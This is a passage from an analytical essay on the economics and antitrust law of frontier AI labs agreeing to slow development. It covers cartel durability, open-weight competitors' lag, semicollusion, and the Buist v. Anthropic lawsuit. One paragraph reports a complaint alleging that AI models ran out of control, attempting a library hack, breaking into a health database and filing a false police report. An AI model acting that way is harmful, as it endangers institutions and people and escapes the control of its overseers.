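The assurance argument also depends on what each lab believes about itself. In the example, a lab stays honest because it expects to lose 0.3 if it races alone. If it put that loss below 0.25, cheating would again be the better choice. Labs tend to think they are more careful than their competitors. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founding idea was that the company could make the risk from AI lower than if it didn't exist. A lab that believes this can fear a race and still think its own secret training run would do little harm. So assurance may well be enough for short delays among labs that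 trust one another, but it is a weak basis for a long freeze, when the temptation is greater and one lab that is optimistic about its own safety could end the agreement.

### How long cartels last

Cartels often last for years, even though their members can gain by secretly cheating. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reports an average duration of about five years across a range of earlier studies. That average is misleading because many cartels collapsed within a year, while many others lasted between five and ten years and a few lasted for decades. In Levenstein and Suslow's later study of 81 cartels, the mean was 8.1 years and the median was seven. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* covers 120 cartels that Brazil's competition authority punished up to 2022. They lasted four years on average, and about a fifth lasted less than three months.

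Most of these figures come from cartels that the authorities discovered, so the figures may exclude cartels that collapsed within a few weeks and any that are still running undetected.

Cheating ends collusion less often than the theory implies. The 2006 survey includes detailed histories of 19 industries with 50 separate periods of collusion. Cheating ended only three of those periods, while new competitors ended just over a third and failure to agree on terms ended about a quarter. Broader statistical studies attribute between 24% and 59% of breakdowns to "cheating and disagreement", but they don't separate the two. In the later sample, cheating was the main reason six cartels ended, although many others survived years of it.

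Successful cartels rarely relied on the drastic punishments theorists describe. Levenstein and Suslow found that these cartels preferred to invest in monitoring and settle disputes. The Sugar Institute, an association of American sugar refiners, acted as a kind of court where an accused firm could prove its innocence. Its members mostly ignored or matched violations instead of starting a price war.

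In the later study, Levenstein and Suslow found evidence of actual retaliation in only 19% of the cartels, and those cartels were significantly more likely to collapse on their own. The third of cartels that had a plan for compensating members were significantly less likely to collapse that way. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a firm that sold well above its quota had to buy vitamins from the others at the end of the year. The study doesn't prove that retaliation destroys cartels, since firms that punish each other usually disagree about the terms already. Still, a safety coalition might do better with small, agreed penalties, such as paying for other labs' safety research, than with a threat to race.

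A cartel was also more likely to collapse when a member earned too little to cover its interest payments, but general interest rates made no difference. A lab running out of money would probably be the least reliable member of a coalition, even if it feared AI as much as the others did.

Almost 80% of the 81 cartels ended with action by an antitrust authority. Some were already breaking down by then, as when Shell reported a wax cartel in March 2005, the month after its members had failed to agree on prices. But enforcement clearly shortens cartels' lives, and a safety coalition with an antitrust exemption would not face it. Among the studies in the 2006 survey, the longest average duration was ten years, for legal Japanese export cartels that had the active support of the state. An exemption would prolong useful restraint and any collusion that came with it.

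The speed of change in AI is a reason to expect less collusion. One study in the survey found that collusion was most likely in markets with moderate growth and less likely in fast-growing or fast-shrinking ones. Rapid growth makes the future harder to predict, and cartels often fail when conditions change and members can't agree on new terms. A price agreement for steel or vitamins might need adjusting once a year, while labs that agreed on a training limit in winter might have to renegotiate it by summer, when they might also disagree about who was ahead.

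## Outsiders, unequal members and competition that moves elsewhere

Even if every lab in a safety coalition follows the agreement, the labs may earn nothing extra from their restraint. Customers can turn to developers outside the coalition, and labs that stop competing on capability may compete harder on something else. In Levenstein and Suslow's case histories, new competitors ended collusion far more often than cheating did.

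### Why it pays to stay outside

d’Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, worked out when a cartel can hold together although other firms stay out of it. In their model all firms have the same costs. The cartel sets the price that earns its members the most, and outsiders sell as much as they like at that price. Members have to sell less to keep the price up, so an outsider always earns more than a member. George Stigler had noticed the same problem with mergers in 1950. A firm that promotes one, he wrote, can expect from the others "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

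Members don't necessarily leave, however. A departure shrinks the cartel and lowers the price, and when there are few firms the price may fall so far that leaving is a mistake. Let M(k) be a member's profit when the cartel has k members, and O(k) an outsider's. The cartel is stable if it meets two conditions:

- M(k) ≥ O(k − 1), so no member gains by leaving.
- O(k) ≥ M(k + 1), so no outsider gains by joining.

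With a finite number of firms, at least one cartel size always meets both conditions, but it may be a small one. In the example that d’Aspremont and colleagues give, n firms face a total demand of n(1 − p), and producing q units costs a firm q²/2. For five firms, with profits multiplied by 1,000, the results are:

| Members | Price | Member's profit | Outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – | 125 |
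| 2 | 0.52 | 130 | 136 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 137 | 151 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 149 | 177 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 167 | – |

With five firms, only a cartel of three is stable. A member's profit would fall from 137 to 136 if it left, and an outsider's would fall from 151 to 149 if it joined. The three raise the price by about 10%, whereas all five together could raise it by a third. Three is still the only stable size when there are more firms, but in an industry of 20, a cartel of three raises the price by less than 1%.

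The model assumes that when one member leaves, the others keep the cartel going. If they all went back to competing, a firm that left the cartel of five would earn 125 instead of 177, so everyone would stay. The condition in Anthropic's offer to pause can likewise keep the big labs in, but it gives the coalition no leverage over a developer that it has already accepted going without. That developer can also do more damage than an outsider in the model, because it can build a better product than the members are allowed to.

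### How far behind the outsiders are

The most important outsiders publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag as the number of days since a proprietary model on public sale first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index that Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. An Anthropic model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

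Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted in June that the gap had widened slightly since the previous October. Reports of a rapidly closing gap mostly compare scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6% in June, down from 9% in May, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3% by October. A small difference in scores can still mean months of work. Kimi's 93-day lag, for example, corresponds to a gap of only 8% on Raschka's index.

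Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to using any single figure for the gap because it hides which capabilities trail. Hacking ability, one of the main reasons for wanting a ceiling, seems to trail by more than the average. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

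These figures cover only models on public sale, and labs may have had equally good ones in private for some time. The public lag is the right measure for the labs' profits, since nobody can buy a private model, but the private lag also matters for safety.

If the frontier had frozen on 3 December and outsiders had kept to these lags, they would have matched it between February and July. They might have taken longer, because followers learn a lot from the leaders' models and would have had less to copy. If they didn't slow down, though, the lag would limit the coalition's safety benefit as well as its profit, because after about half a year someone else would have a model that could hack as well as the ones the coalition had stopped at.

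### How long a freeze would pay

In the two-lab model, each lab earned 1/2 per quarter under a complete freeze and 1/3 in a race. If an outsider's model becomes as capable as the labs', and its price and inconvenience add up to 0.9 for every customer, each lab keeps only the customers for whom its own price plus their distance from it is less than 0.9. Each lab then does best by charging 0.45 and serving 45% of the market, which earns it about 0.20 per quarter. The outsider wins only a tenth of the customers, but it forces the labs to cut their price by more than half.

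A freeze therefore earns each lab an extra 0.17 per quarter until the outsider catches up. From then on it costs the lab 0.13 per quarter, assuming that a race would have kept the outsider at a safe distance. Leaving aside impatience, the labs have lost everything they gained once the freeze has lasted about 2.3 times as long as the lag:

| Outsider's lag | Longest freeze that pays |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 months |
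| 4 months | 9 months |
| 7 months | 16 months |

The 0.9 is invented, and a real outsider would start taking business before it had caught up, which would shorten all three periods. Slowing down is cheaper than stopping because it gives the labs more time: an outsider four months behind would need eight months to catch up if they continued at half speed, compared with four if they stopped. Still, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and on these numbers a complete freeze of that length would probably lose the labs money.

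The threat to prices is already visible. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They described a widespread fear that cheap models this good will turn AI into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the frontier labs' margins. By August, Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March.

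The lag also depends on which companies a restraint covers. A federal law could bind Amazon but not Moonshot. If customers had no access to Chinese models, the nearest open competitor would be about six months behind instead of three, and a freeze could stay profitable for about 13 months. Amodei wants the United States to maintain export controls while it seeks an understanding with China. Keeping advanced chips from Chinese developers would protect both the safety benefit of a slowdown and the labs' extra profit.

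Exemptions for small developers have the opposite effect. The investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of seeking rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. In Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Firms that wanted to protect their prices would be unlikely to choose such exemptions, because they leave outsiders free to undercut them. Leaving outsiders unrestricted also weakens the safety case for the rules, at least once the exempt models become dangerous.

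### Leaders and followers

So far the labs have been equally good. Suppose instead that one leads the other by 0.9 in the units of the two-lab model. Whether each would like a restraint depends on its form, and on what would happen without it:

| | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop where they are | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Common ceiling at the leader's level; the follower copies its way up | 0.50 | 0.50 |
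| Race in which the follower first catches up by copying | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Race without copying | 1.20 | 0.00 |

If followers can copy, the leader gains most by freezing the ranking, while the follower would rather race. Both could accept a common ceiling, since it gives each more than a race does. The leader could also pay the follower to accept a freeze, because the leader gains about 0.51 from it and the follower loses only 0.09. But paying a rival to stay behind would be close to an admission of collusion.

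If nobody can copy, the preferences are reversed, so the leader wants to race and the follower wants to stop. The leader already has more customers, so an improvement earns it more than the follower. It invests 1.9 while the follower invests 0.1, the lead triples, and the leader takes 95% of the market.

This makes the labs' motives hard to infer. Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model in early December. Karpf argues that Anthropic's pacing proposals all benefit the company, which is plausible if rivals would otherwise catch up. But if AI-assisted research lets leads grow, Anthropic would be giving up a very valuable and growing lead. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Because their companies are behind, they would gain from a freeze if leads grow and from a common ceiling if leads don't.

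Each side's proposal happens to suit its position. Pachocki's limits on a common score would let OpenAI catch up with whichever lab reached them first. Amodei's waiting periods are the same for every lab, so they tend to preserve the labs' order. Both men gave safety reasons, and two proposals are too few to show a pattern, but labs that want different kinds of restriction will find it harder to settle on one without negotiating openly.

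### Shareholders who expect growth

Anthropic also has new shareholders who may dislike any restraint. It went public on 19 November and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day, according to the Associated Press. That is about 27 times its annual revenue at the August rate of $65 billion, which Kahn reports, citing Bloomberg. The rate was $47 billion in May and less than a seventh of the August figure at the end of 2025. Karpf notes that Anthropic boasted of a total potential market of $30 trillion. Investors who buy at this valuation are counting on years of rapid growth, and a long freeze would put that growth at risk even if it raised profit for a few quarters.

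Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against its shareholders' returns. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for that mission. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes had little choice.

Shareholders may object less to a short delay in training than to a delay in sales. Epoch AI estimated in June that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the computing power available to produce them. While that lasts, a lab can earn more by serving more customers with its existing models.

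### When firms restrain one thing and race on another

Economists say firms semi-collude when they collude on one dimension and compete on another. *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets* (Fershtman and Muller, 1986) studies firms that agree on prices but compete in building capacity. *Disadvantageous semicollusion* (Fershtman and Gandal, 1994) shows that such firms can earn less than if they had never colluded.

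Steen and Sørgard (2009), in *Semicollusion*, work through the argument with two firms that face a total demand of 1 − p. The firms first build capacity at a cost of γ per unit, where γ is below 1/4, and then sell at no further cost. If they compete at both stages, each builds a capacity of (1 − γ)/3 and earns a profit of (1 − γ)²/9.

If they agree on the monopoly price of 1/2, they sell 1/2 between them and take in 1/4. They divide the sales in proportion to capacity, so a firm with capacity k, whose rival has capacity m, earns

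(1/4) × k/(k + m) − γk

Each firm now builds extra capacity to win a larger share. They stop at 1/(16γ) each, where half of their revenue has gone into capacity, and each earns 1/16. Cheaper capacity doesn't help, because they simply build more of it. With γ at 0.2, the comparison is:

| | Capacity per firm | Sales per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete on both | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.467 | 0.071 |
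| Collude on price only | 0.313 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.063 |

The higher price reduces each firm's profit by about 12%. But once the capacity exists, agreeing on the price still raises their profits, so the firms can't easily avoid this loss.

Norway's three cement makers ran a price cartel and divided the home market according to each company's capacity, so each built more than it needed and exported the surplus at prices that didn't cover the cost of the plant. By the time they merged in 1968, the country was worse off under the cartel than it would have been under ordinary competition, according to a study that Steen and Sørgard describe.

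A capability ceiling need not backfire on the labs too, because they would be colluding in the opposite order. They would restrain research, the slow decision, and then compete on price, the quick one. Steen and Sørgard point out that firms can't lose by colluding at the first stage. If firms choose their research jointly, they can always choose the amount they would have done as competitors, so any other amount they choose must be at least as profitable.

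That guarantee has gaps. A safety coalition would set its ceiling according to the danger and might go well past the most profitable point. The guarantee also covers only decisions the labs make together, so they could still spend the savings on data centres, sales staff or any training the ceiling doesn't limit. If they also began to coordinate prices, each customer would be worth more to them, and they might overbuild data centres much as the cement makers overbuilt plants.

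### Computing power set free

A lab that trains less can use the spare chips to serve customers. Suppose two labs each have enough computing power for 5 units of service. Each uses 2 units for training and sells the other 3. The price is 12 minus total sales, or 6. If a ceiling on training leads each lab to move 1 unit from training to customers, total sales rise from 6 to 8, the price falls to 4, and each lab's revenue falls from 18 to 16.

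Each lab does this willingly, because if it alone left its spare chips idle, it would sell 3 units at a price of 5 and take in only 15. Together they would do better to leave the chips idle and keep the price at 6, the monopoly price in this example. Idle chips during a shortage would therefore suggest collusion. In practice demand is growing, so customers might notice shorter queues and looser usage limits before any price cut. The extra supply might also be temporary, because the labs could order fewer chips for the following year.

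A ceiling may also push prices down by making models easier to swap. In the two-lab model, this cancelled the benefit of a freeze when the cost of distance fell to 2/3. At 1/2, each lab earns only 0.25, less than in a race. Labs can resist this by making their products less alike, as firms that expect to compete on price often try to do. For example, one lab might concentrate on programmers and another on hospitals.

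### Whether restraint would spread to prices

But labs with a settled ranking may also find it easier to keep prices up. They would no longer have to guess how much better a rival's next model will be, so their prices could stay in a stable order. A shared ceiling would also give them more to lose by cheating on price. Steen and Sørgard describe work by the economist Stephen Martin in which firms that cheat on price are punished more heavily because they also lose their cooperation on research.

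In the two-lab model, this extra punishment makes little difference. Suppose the labs charge 3 instead of 1, earn 1.5 each, and need one quarter to respond to a price cut. To sustain the high price, they need a discount factor of at least 0.33 if cheating on price ends only the high prices, and at least 0.30 if it also ends the ceiling. Either way, a price of 3 would attract every outsider close enough to compete.

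Pressure could also come from inside the coalition. *R&D Cooperatives and Market Collusion* cites Alexis Jacquemin's argument that research partnerships are fragile when the partners compete in the product market, because each fears making the other too strong. Labs with that fear might also want an understanding about prices or customers.

Lower quality is still the most certain effect of a binding ceiling, since its purpose is to limit capability. For existing models, the evidence suggests that in the first months labs are more likely to increase output and lower prices than to coordinate prices. Customers want more than the labs can supply, cheap alternatives are a few months behind, and no public evidence shows the labs coordinating on price. Coordinated pricing could become more likely if a law shut out foreign models or the labs cut back on chips together.

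Price and margin data could show which way things were going:

| | Competition has moved elsewhere | Restraint has spread to prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a given level of capability | Keeps falling | Levels off while the cost of serving falls |
| Gross margin on serving customers | Narrows | Widens |
| Computing power freed from training | Serves customers | Stands idle despite unmet demand |
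| Outsiders' share of use | Grows slowly, as labs match their prices | Grows quickly, unless something keeps outsiders out |

Gross margin, the part of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, would be a better guide than total profit because it excludes training spending. A lab that spends less on training earns more total profit in both cases. Gross margin can also widen for innocent reasons, such as a chip shortage that raises prices everywhere. Companies that run open-weight models face the same shortage, so it would be useful to check whether the labs' margins rise faster than theirs after a ceiling takes effect.

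## When public statements amount to an agreement

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, four subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow down. They say the companies did so publicly, through an essay and a few posts. It would take several quarters of price and margin data to tell whether the labs had stopped competing, and the subscribers sued before any was available.

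The labs have broken Section 1 if the plaintiffs are right, but not if the labs only voiced a common worry and then each did what it thought best.

### One week in September

The dates matter a good deal to the case. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, and Stan describe the sequence that the plaintiffs rely on:

| Date | What the plaintiffs say happened |
|---|---|
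| July | Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sign a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Company representatives begin to meet regularly as a working group. |
| 12 September, morning | Amodei publishes his plan for pacing the frontier. |
| About an hour later | Elon Musk of SpaceXAI shares it and writes "Dario is right". |
| The same day | Sam Altman writes "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and commits OpenAI to embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, calls the essay the right path forward and links it to an industry standards body that he proposed in July. |
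| 14 September | Altman says AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that OpenAI won't wait for an antitrust exemption. |
| 15 September | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirms that OpenAI has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. |

The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They make a single claim, under Section 1, and ask for triple damages and an injunction.

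Stan notes that the plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. He and Amodei seem to disagree less about the danger than about who should respond to it.

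By 3 October, when Levine last updated his account, the plaintiffs had served all four companies and none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins has set the first case conference for 23 December. No court has certified a class or ruled on any of the allegations. The defences discussed below are therefore predictions.

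To win damages, the plaintiffs have to establish three things:

- The companies made an agreement.
- The agreement restrains output or quality.
- Subscribers lost money because of it.

### Did they agree?

Before letting a case proceed, a judge will ask whether the complaint states enough facts, which the judge assumes to be true, to make an agreement plausible and not merely conceivable. The test comes from *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which telephone customers accused the big regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. Congress had opened local markets to competition in 1996, yet none of the companies had made a serious attempt to enter a neighbour's territory. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because companies that had always been monopolies at home had an obvious reason to stay there, even without an agreement.

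The phone customers also quoted the chief executive of Qwest, who had said that competing in a neighbour's territory might be a good way to turn a quick dollar, "but that doesn't make it right". The majority didn't think this was enough to suggest an agreement. Justice Stevens, dissenting, would at least have made the companies answer the charge.

The phone customers could point to years of parallel conduct but hardly any public statements about it, whereas the AI subscribers can point to many public statements but, so far, little parallel conduct.

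Their boldest argument is that the posts *are* the agreement, so the judge doesn't need to infer one. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, treats evidence of an agreement as direct only if it is explicit and requires no inference. "Dario is right" doesn't meet that standard, since people often think a rival is right without promising to act on it. Altman went further, but he committed OpenAI only to admitting evaluators, which by itself slows nobody down. Amodei also treated limits on pace as a separate step, parts of which would need government support. It is hard to see how rivals could have accepted, within hours, an arrangement that its proposer thought the law didn't yet allow.

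The plaintiffs' best precedent is probably *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to require the cheaper cinemas, which showed films later, to charge at least 25 cents. Each letter named all eight recipients, so every distributor knew what the others had received. There was no evidence that the distributors had discussed the request with each other, but they largely complied. The Supreme Court held that joining in "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited" was enough to establish a conspiracy. Amodei's essay also reached all his main rivals at once, and each could see the others' replies.

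But the distributors also complied with the request in the letter. Plaintiffs who sued Atlantic City casino hotels over room prices tried a similar theory. They alleged that each hotel used the same pricing software "knowing and precisely because" the others had agreed to use it, a passage FTC and DOJ (2024) quoted in a brief in the case. The hotels had at least adopted the software, but the district court still dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged a conspiracy, according to Justia. The plaintiffs appealed.

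### When executives talk to investors

Several courts have had to decide whether rivals reached an agreement by talking in public, usually on calls with investors. In October 2008 an analyst asked AirTran's chief executive about charging for checked bags. He said AirTran had the software ready but preferred to follow, and was holding off mainly because Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta, had no such fee. Within three weeks Delta announced a $15 fee for the first bag, and AirTran did the same a week later. A judge let the passengers' case go ahead in 2010. After years of evidence-gathering, he ruled for the airlines in 2017 because the passengers had not shown that Delta acted on an understanding with AirTran, and an appeals court agreed.

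Passengers who accused the four largest US airlines of jointly limiting the number of seats did better. They relied partly on executives' public praise for "capacity discipline". The judge allowed the case to proceed in 2016, and American and Southwest settled for a combined $60 million. In 2023 she refused to rule for Delta and United without a trial.

A ruling about memory chips is more worrying for the *Buist* plaintiffs, because it binds their court. Buyers alleged that Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix, which made nearly all the world's DRAM chips, had held back supply and signalled their restraint in public statements. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case because it thought the companies' behaviour was as consistent with each watching the others and deciding for itself as with an agreement. The chip makers had slowed the growth of their output, and no one has yet shown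 as much about the AI labs.

### Plus factors

Without direct evidence, plaintiffs rely on plus factors, circumstances that are hard to explain unless the firms had an agreement. The table lists those the *Buist* plaintiffs can use, along with replies the labs are likely to make:

| Plus factor | Evidence for it | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same | The July statement on competitive pressure | Each lab has its own reasons to be careful |
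| A motive to collude | Amodei's phrase "without sacrificing commercial advantage" | Every firm would like less competition |
| Contact between rivals | The working group, and Lehane's confirmation | The group discussed testing and security |
| A sudden common change | Replies from three rivals on the day of the essay | The replies were opinions, and nobody changed a product |
| Awareness of breaking the law | Amodei's call for a waiver, and Altman's refusal to wait for one | Careful companies ask about the law |

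The labs have a strong claim that each has its own reasons to slow down. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in a California state court in November, four advocacy groups sued the same companies and Meta for letting their models run out of control. The groups cite an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a break-in at an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A lab that might have to pay for such incidents or face a court order over them has reason to slow down whatever its rivals do. Amodei also urged every frontier company to act as if the July break-in had been its own. A shock that hits a whole industry often leads rivals to make similar changes at the same time without any agreement.

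The July statement weakens this defence. The executives who signed it said that competition keeps them from slowing down alone, so they will find it awkward to claim later that each did so independently. They could still point to OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run. The two decisions came about two months apart and concerned different stages of development, so they look more like separate judgments than a common plan.

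The plaintiffs rely most on the remarks about a waiver. According to Stan, they treat Amodei's question about the law as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. But both remarks can be read the other way. Fortune quotes Amodei as saying that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests that the companies hadn't yet had those conversations. Altman said OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence", and that work could have been outside evaluation, which requires no agreement on pace. It would also be odd to punish companies for asking whether their plans are legal, since those that never asked would then be safer.

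Lehane's remark is harder to explain away. It shows that three of the companies were already working together before Amodei publicly asked for a waiver, but not what they were working on. If the group compared methods for testing models, the labs have little to fear, since the Ninth Circuit held in 2015, in a case about guitar prices, that attending trade meetings where rivals swap information and advocate strategies doesn't by itself suggest an illegal agreement. If the group discussed the size or timing of training runs, the posts of 12 September would look like public signs of a private understanding. The plaintiffs can't yet tell which it was, because their complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes.

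That makes the motion to dismiss unusually important. If a judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand the working group's records. Posner let the text-message pricing case proceed at this stage in 2010, but five years later found insufficient evidence of an agreement. The *Buist* complaint might also survive against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though the memory-chip ruling makes even that doubtful. The case against SpaceXAI is much weaker. Its executives don't appear among the July signatories that the plaintiffs cite, and Lehane did not mention it, so the case rests almost entirely on Musk's post.

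The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) argues that no well-advised wrongdoer would choose a public written agreement when a handshake or a wink would do. The argument concerns formal collaborations between competitors, but it also applies here, and suggests that the labs thought they were doing nothing wrong. Their openness is poor evidence that they made no agreement, because people who think an agreement is virtuous have good reason to announce it.

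### An offer that nobody accepts

If a court decided that Amodei made an offer and nobody accepted it, Section 1 would not apply. Other laws can still apply to such an offer, which lawyers call an invitation to collude.

In 1982 Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, telephoned the head of Braniff, told him to raise his fares by 20% and promised to raise American's the next morning. Braniff's chief recorded the call and gave the tape to the government. No agreement existed, so prosecutors relied on Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids attempts to monopolise. An appeals court accepted the theory in 1984 because the two airlines together had about three quarters of the passengers at their shared hub, and would have had monopoly power as soon as Braniff accepted. Prosecutors would struggle to apply this theory to an essay that asked for safety standards and government help.

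The FTC can also use Section 5 against an invitation to collude, even one made in public. Valassis and News America were the only two publishers of the coupon booklets that come with American Sunday newspapers. On a call with analysts in July 2004, Valassis's chief executive said that his company would stop trying to win back market share, would quote News America's customers no less than a stated price, and would return to the price war if News America did not respond in kind. The FTC concluded that investors did not need that much detail and that the message was meant for News America. Valassis settled in 2006 without a fine and promised not to make such an invitation again.

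Anthropic's June offer to pause if others verifiably did the same has a similar structure, since it makes a promise that depends on rivals and implies a return to the race if they refuse. But the offer named no level of capability, no date and no customers, so a rival could not have accepted it without first negotiating the terms. It also had an obvious purpose besides signalling to competitors, which was to argue for a public policy. The offer would have been much closer to the Valassis call if Anthropic had said it would hold its next model below a given score for six months, provided that OpenAI and Google did too. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so the *Buist* plaintiffs would have to prove an actual agreement.

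### Asking the government together

The labs can defend some of their joint efforts to influence government under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had paid for a publicity campaign to get laws passed against their competitors, the truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint efforts to influence legislation, even when their purpose is to hurt a rival. It extended this to lobbying of government officials in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965).

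The rule protecting lobbying almost certainly covers the July petition, which asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI. It would also cover a joint request for a waiver. The plaintiffs appear to have written their complaint to avoid this rule, since they object to the alleged private deal and not to the lobbying. They can still quote the petition, because *Pennington* lets judges admit protected lobbying as evidence of what the parties intended by their other conduct.

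The protection ends when companies impose the restraint themselves. In 1983, lawyers whom Washington, D.C. paid to defend poor clients stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They wanted legislation, the public largely sympathised with them, and the city gave in. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court still held that their boycott was illegal per se. The lawyers were free to lobby for higher fees, but not to withhold their services together until they got them. Labs that jointly delayed their models to pressure Congress into passing a pacing law would be in the same position.

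Hassabis's standards body could also fall outside the protection. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited new members to a private standards association to vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. Many state and local governments routinely adopted the association's code as law. The Court refused to treat the association as a legislature, because its voting members included firms with a financial interest in the result. If frontier labs wrote a pacing standard in a body of their own, they could not count on immunity merely because they hoped governments would adopt it.

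### Did the agreement restrain anything?

The plaintiffs describe a slower rate of improvement as a restraint on both output and quality. The economics is sound, since a ceiling in the two-lab model hurt customers without changing the price. American law doesn't require a price increase either. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, who wanted to use them to check whether treatment was necessary. The Supreme Court condemned the agreement because the dentists had together withheld a service their customers wanted, even though nobody had shown that the agreement made dental care more expensive.

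The dentists' agreement, however, was precise enough that anyone could tell whether a dentist had broken it by sending an X-ray. The statements of 12 September set no limits on scores, computing power or dates, so it is impossible to say whether OpenAI breached the alleged agreement by releasing GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. An agreement doesn't have to be detailed to be illegal, and rivals who agree to "go easy" on each other have still made one, but the vaguer an understanding is, the more it resembles an opinion rather than an agreement.

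The labs will probably argue that they agreed only on embedded evaluators and safety tests, and that these make their products better. If the working group's records support that, this part of the claim would fail. If the records instead mention a limit on training, the dispute moves to the separate questions of whether the per se rule applies and how much weight a court would give a safety purpose.

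### What subscribers lost

The *Buist* plaintiffs pay the same price as before but say they are getting less for it, whereas plaintiffs in price-fixing suits usually point to a price increase. Labs sell subscriptions partly on the promise of regular improvements, so a subscriber overpays if an agreement slows those improvements. Levine reports that the plaintiffs call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge".

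Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and, by next spring, an agreement has made it worth 10% less than it would have been under competition. The overcharge is then $2 a month per subscriber. For 10 million subscribers over six months, that is $120 million, or $360 million in treble damages.

The 10% would be difficult to establish, because a court would need to know which models the labs would have released without the agreement and what those models would have been worth to subscribers. Internal release plans from before the working group first met would help, but the plaintiffs would have to exclude every delay a lab chose for its own reasons, such as the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Supreme Court allows a rough estimate of the amount lost, on the principle that a wrongdoer should not benefit from uncertainty it has caused, but it requires stricter proof that plaintiffs suffered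 any loss at all.

The plaintiffs concede that they have a timing problem on that point. They sued six days after the essay, and labs take months to develop a model. Every model on sale on 18 September had been trained before the alleged agreement was complete, so a subscriber who cancelled that day had probably lost nothing. The plaintiffs reply that the agreement has already changed the labs' incentives to invest and to release models, which may be true, but any loss to subscribers from that change would come later.

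Private plaintiffs have a better chance of an injunction, since the Clayton Act, the statute that lets private parties sue over antitrust violations, allows one against "threatened loss or damage". An injunction could also avoid Turner's worry about remedies, because the court could forbid the labs to discuss pace with one another without ordering anyone to release a dangerous model.

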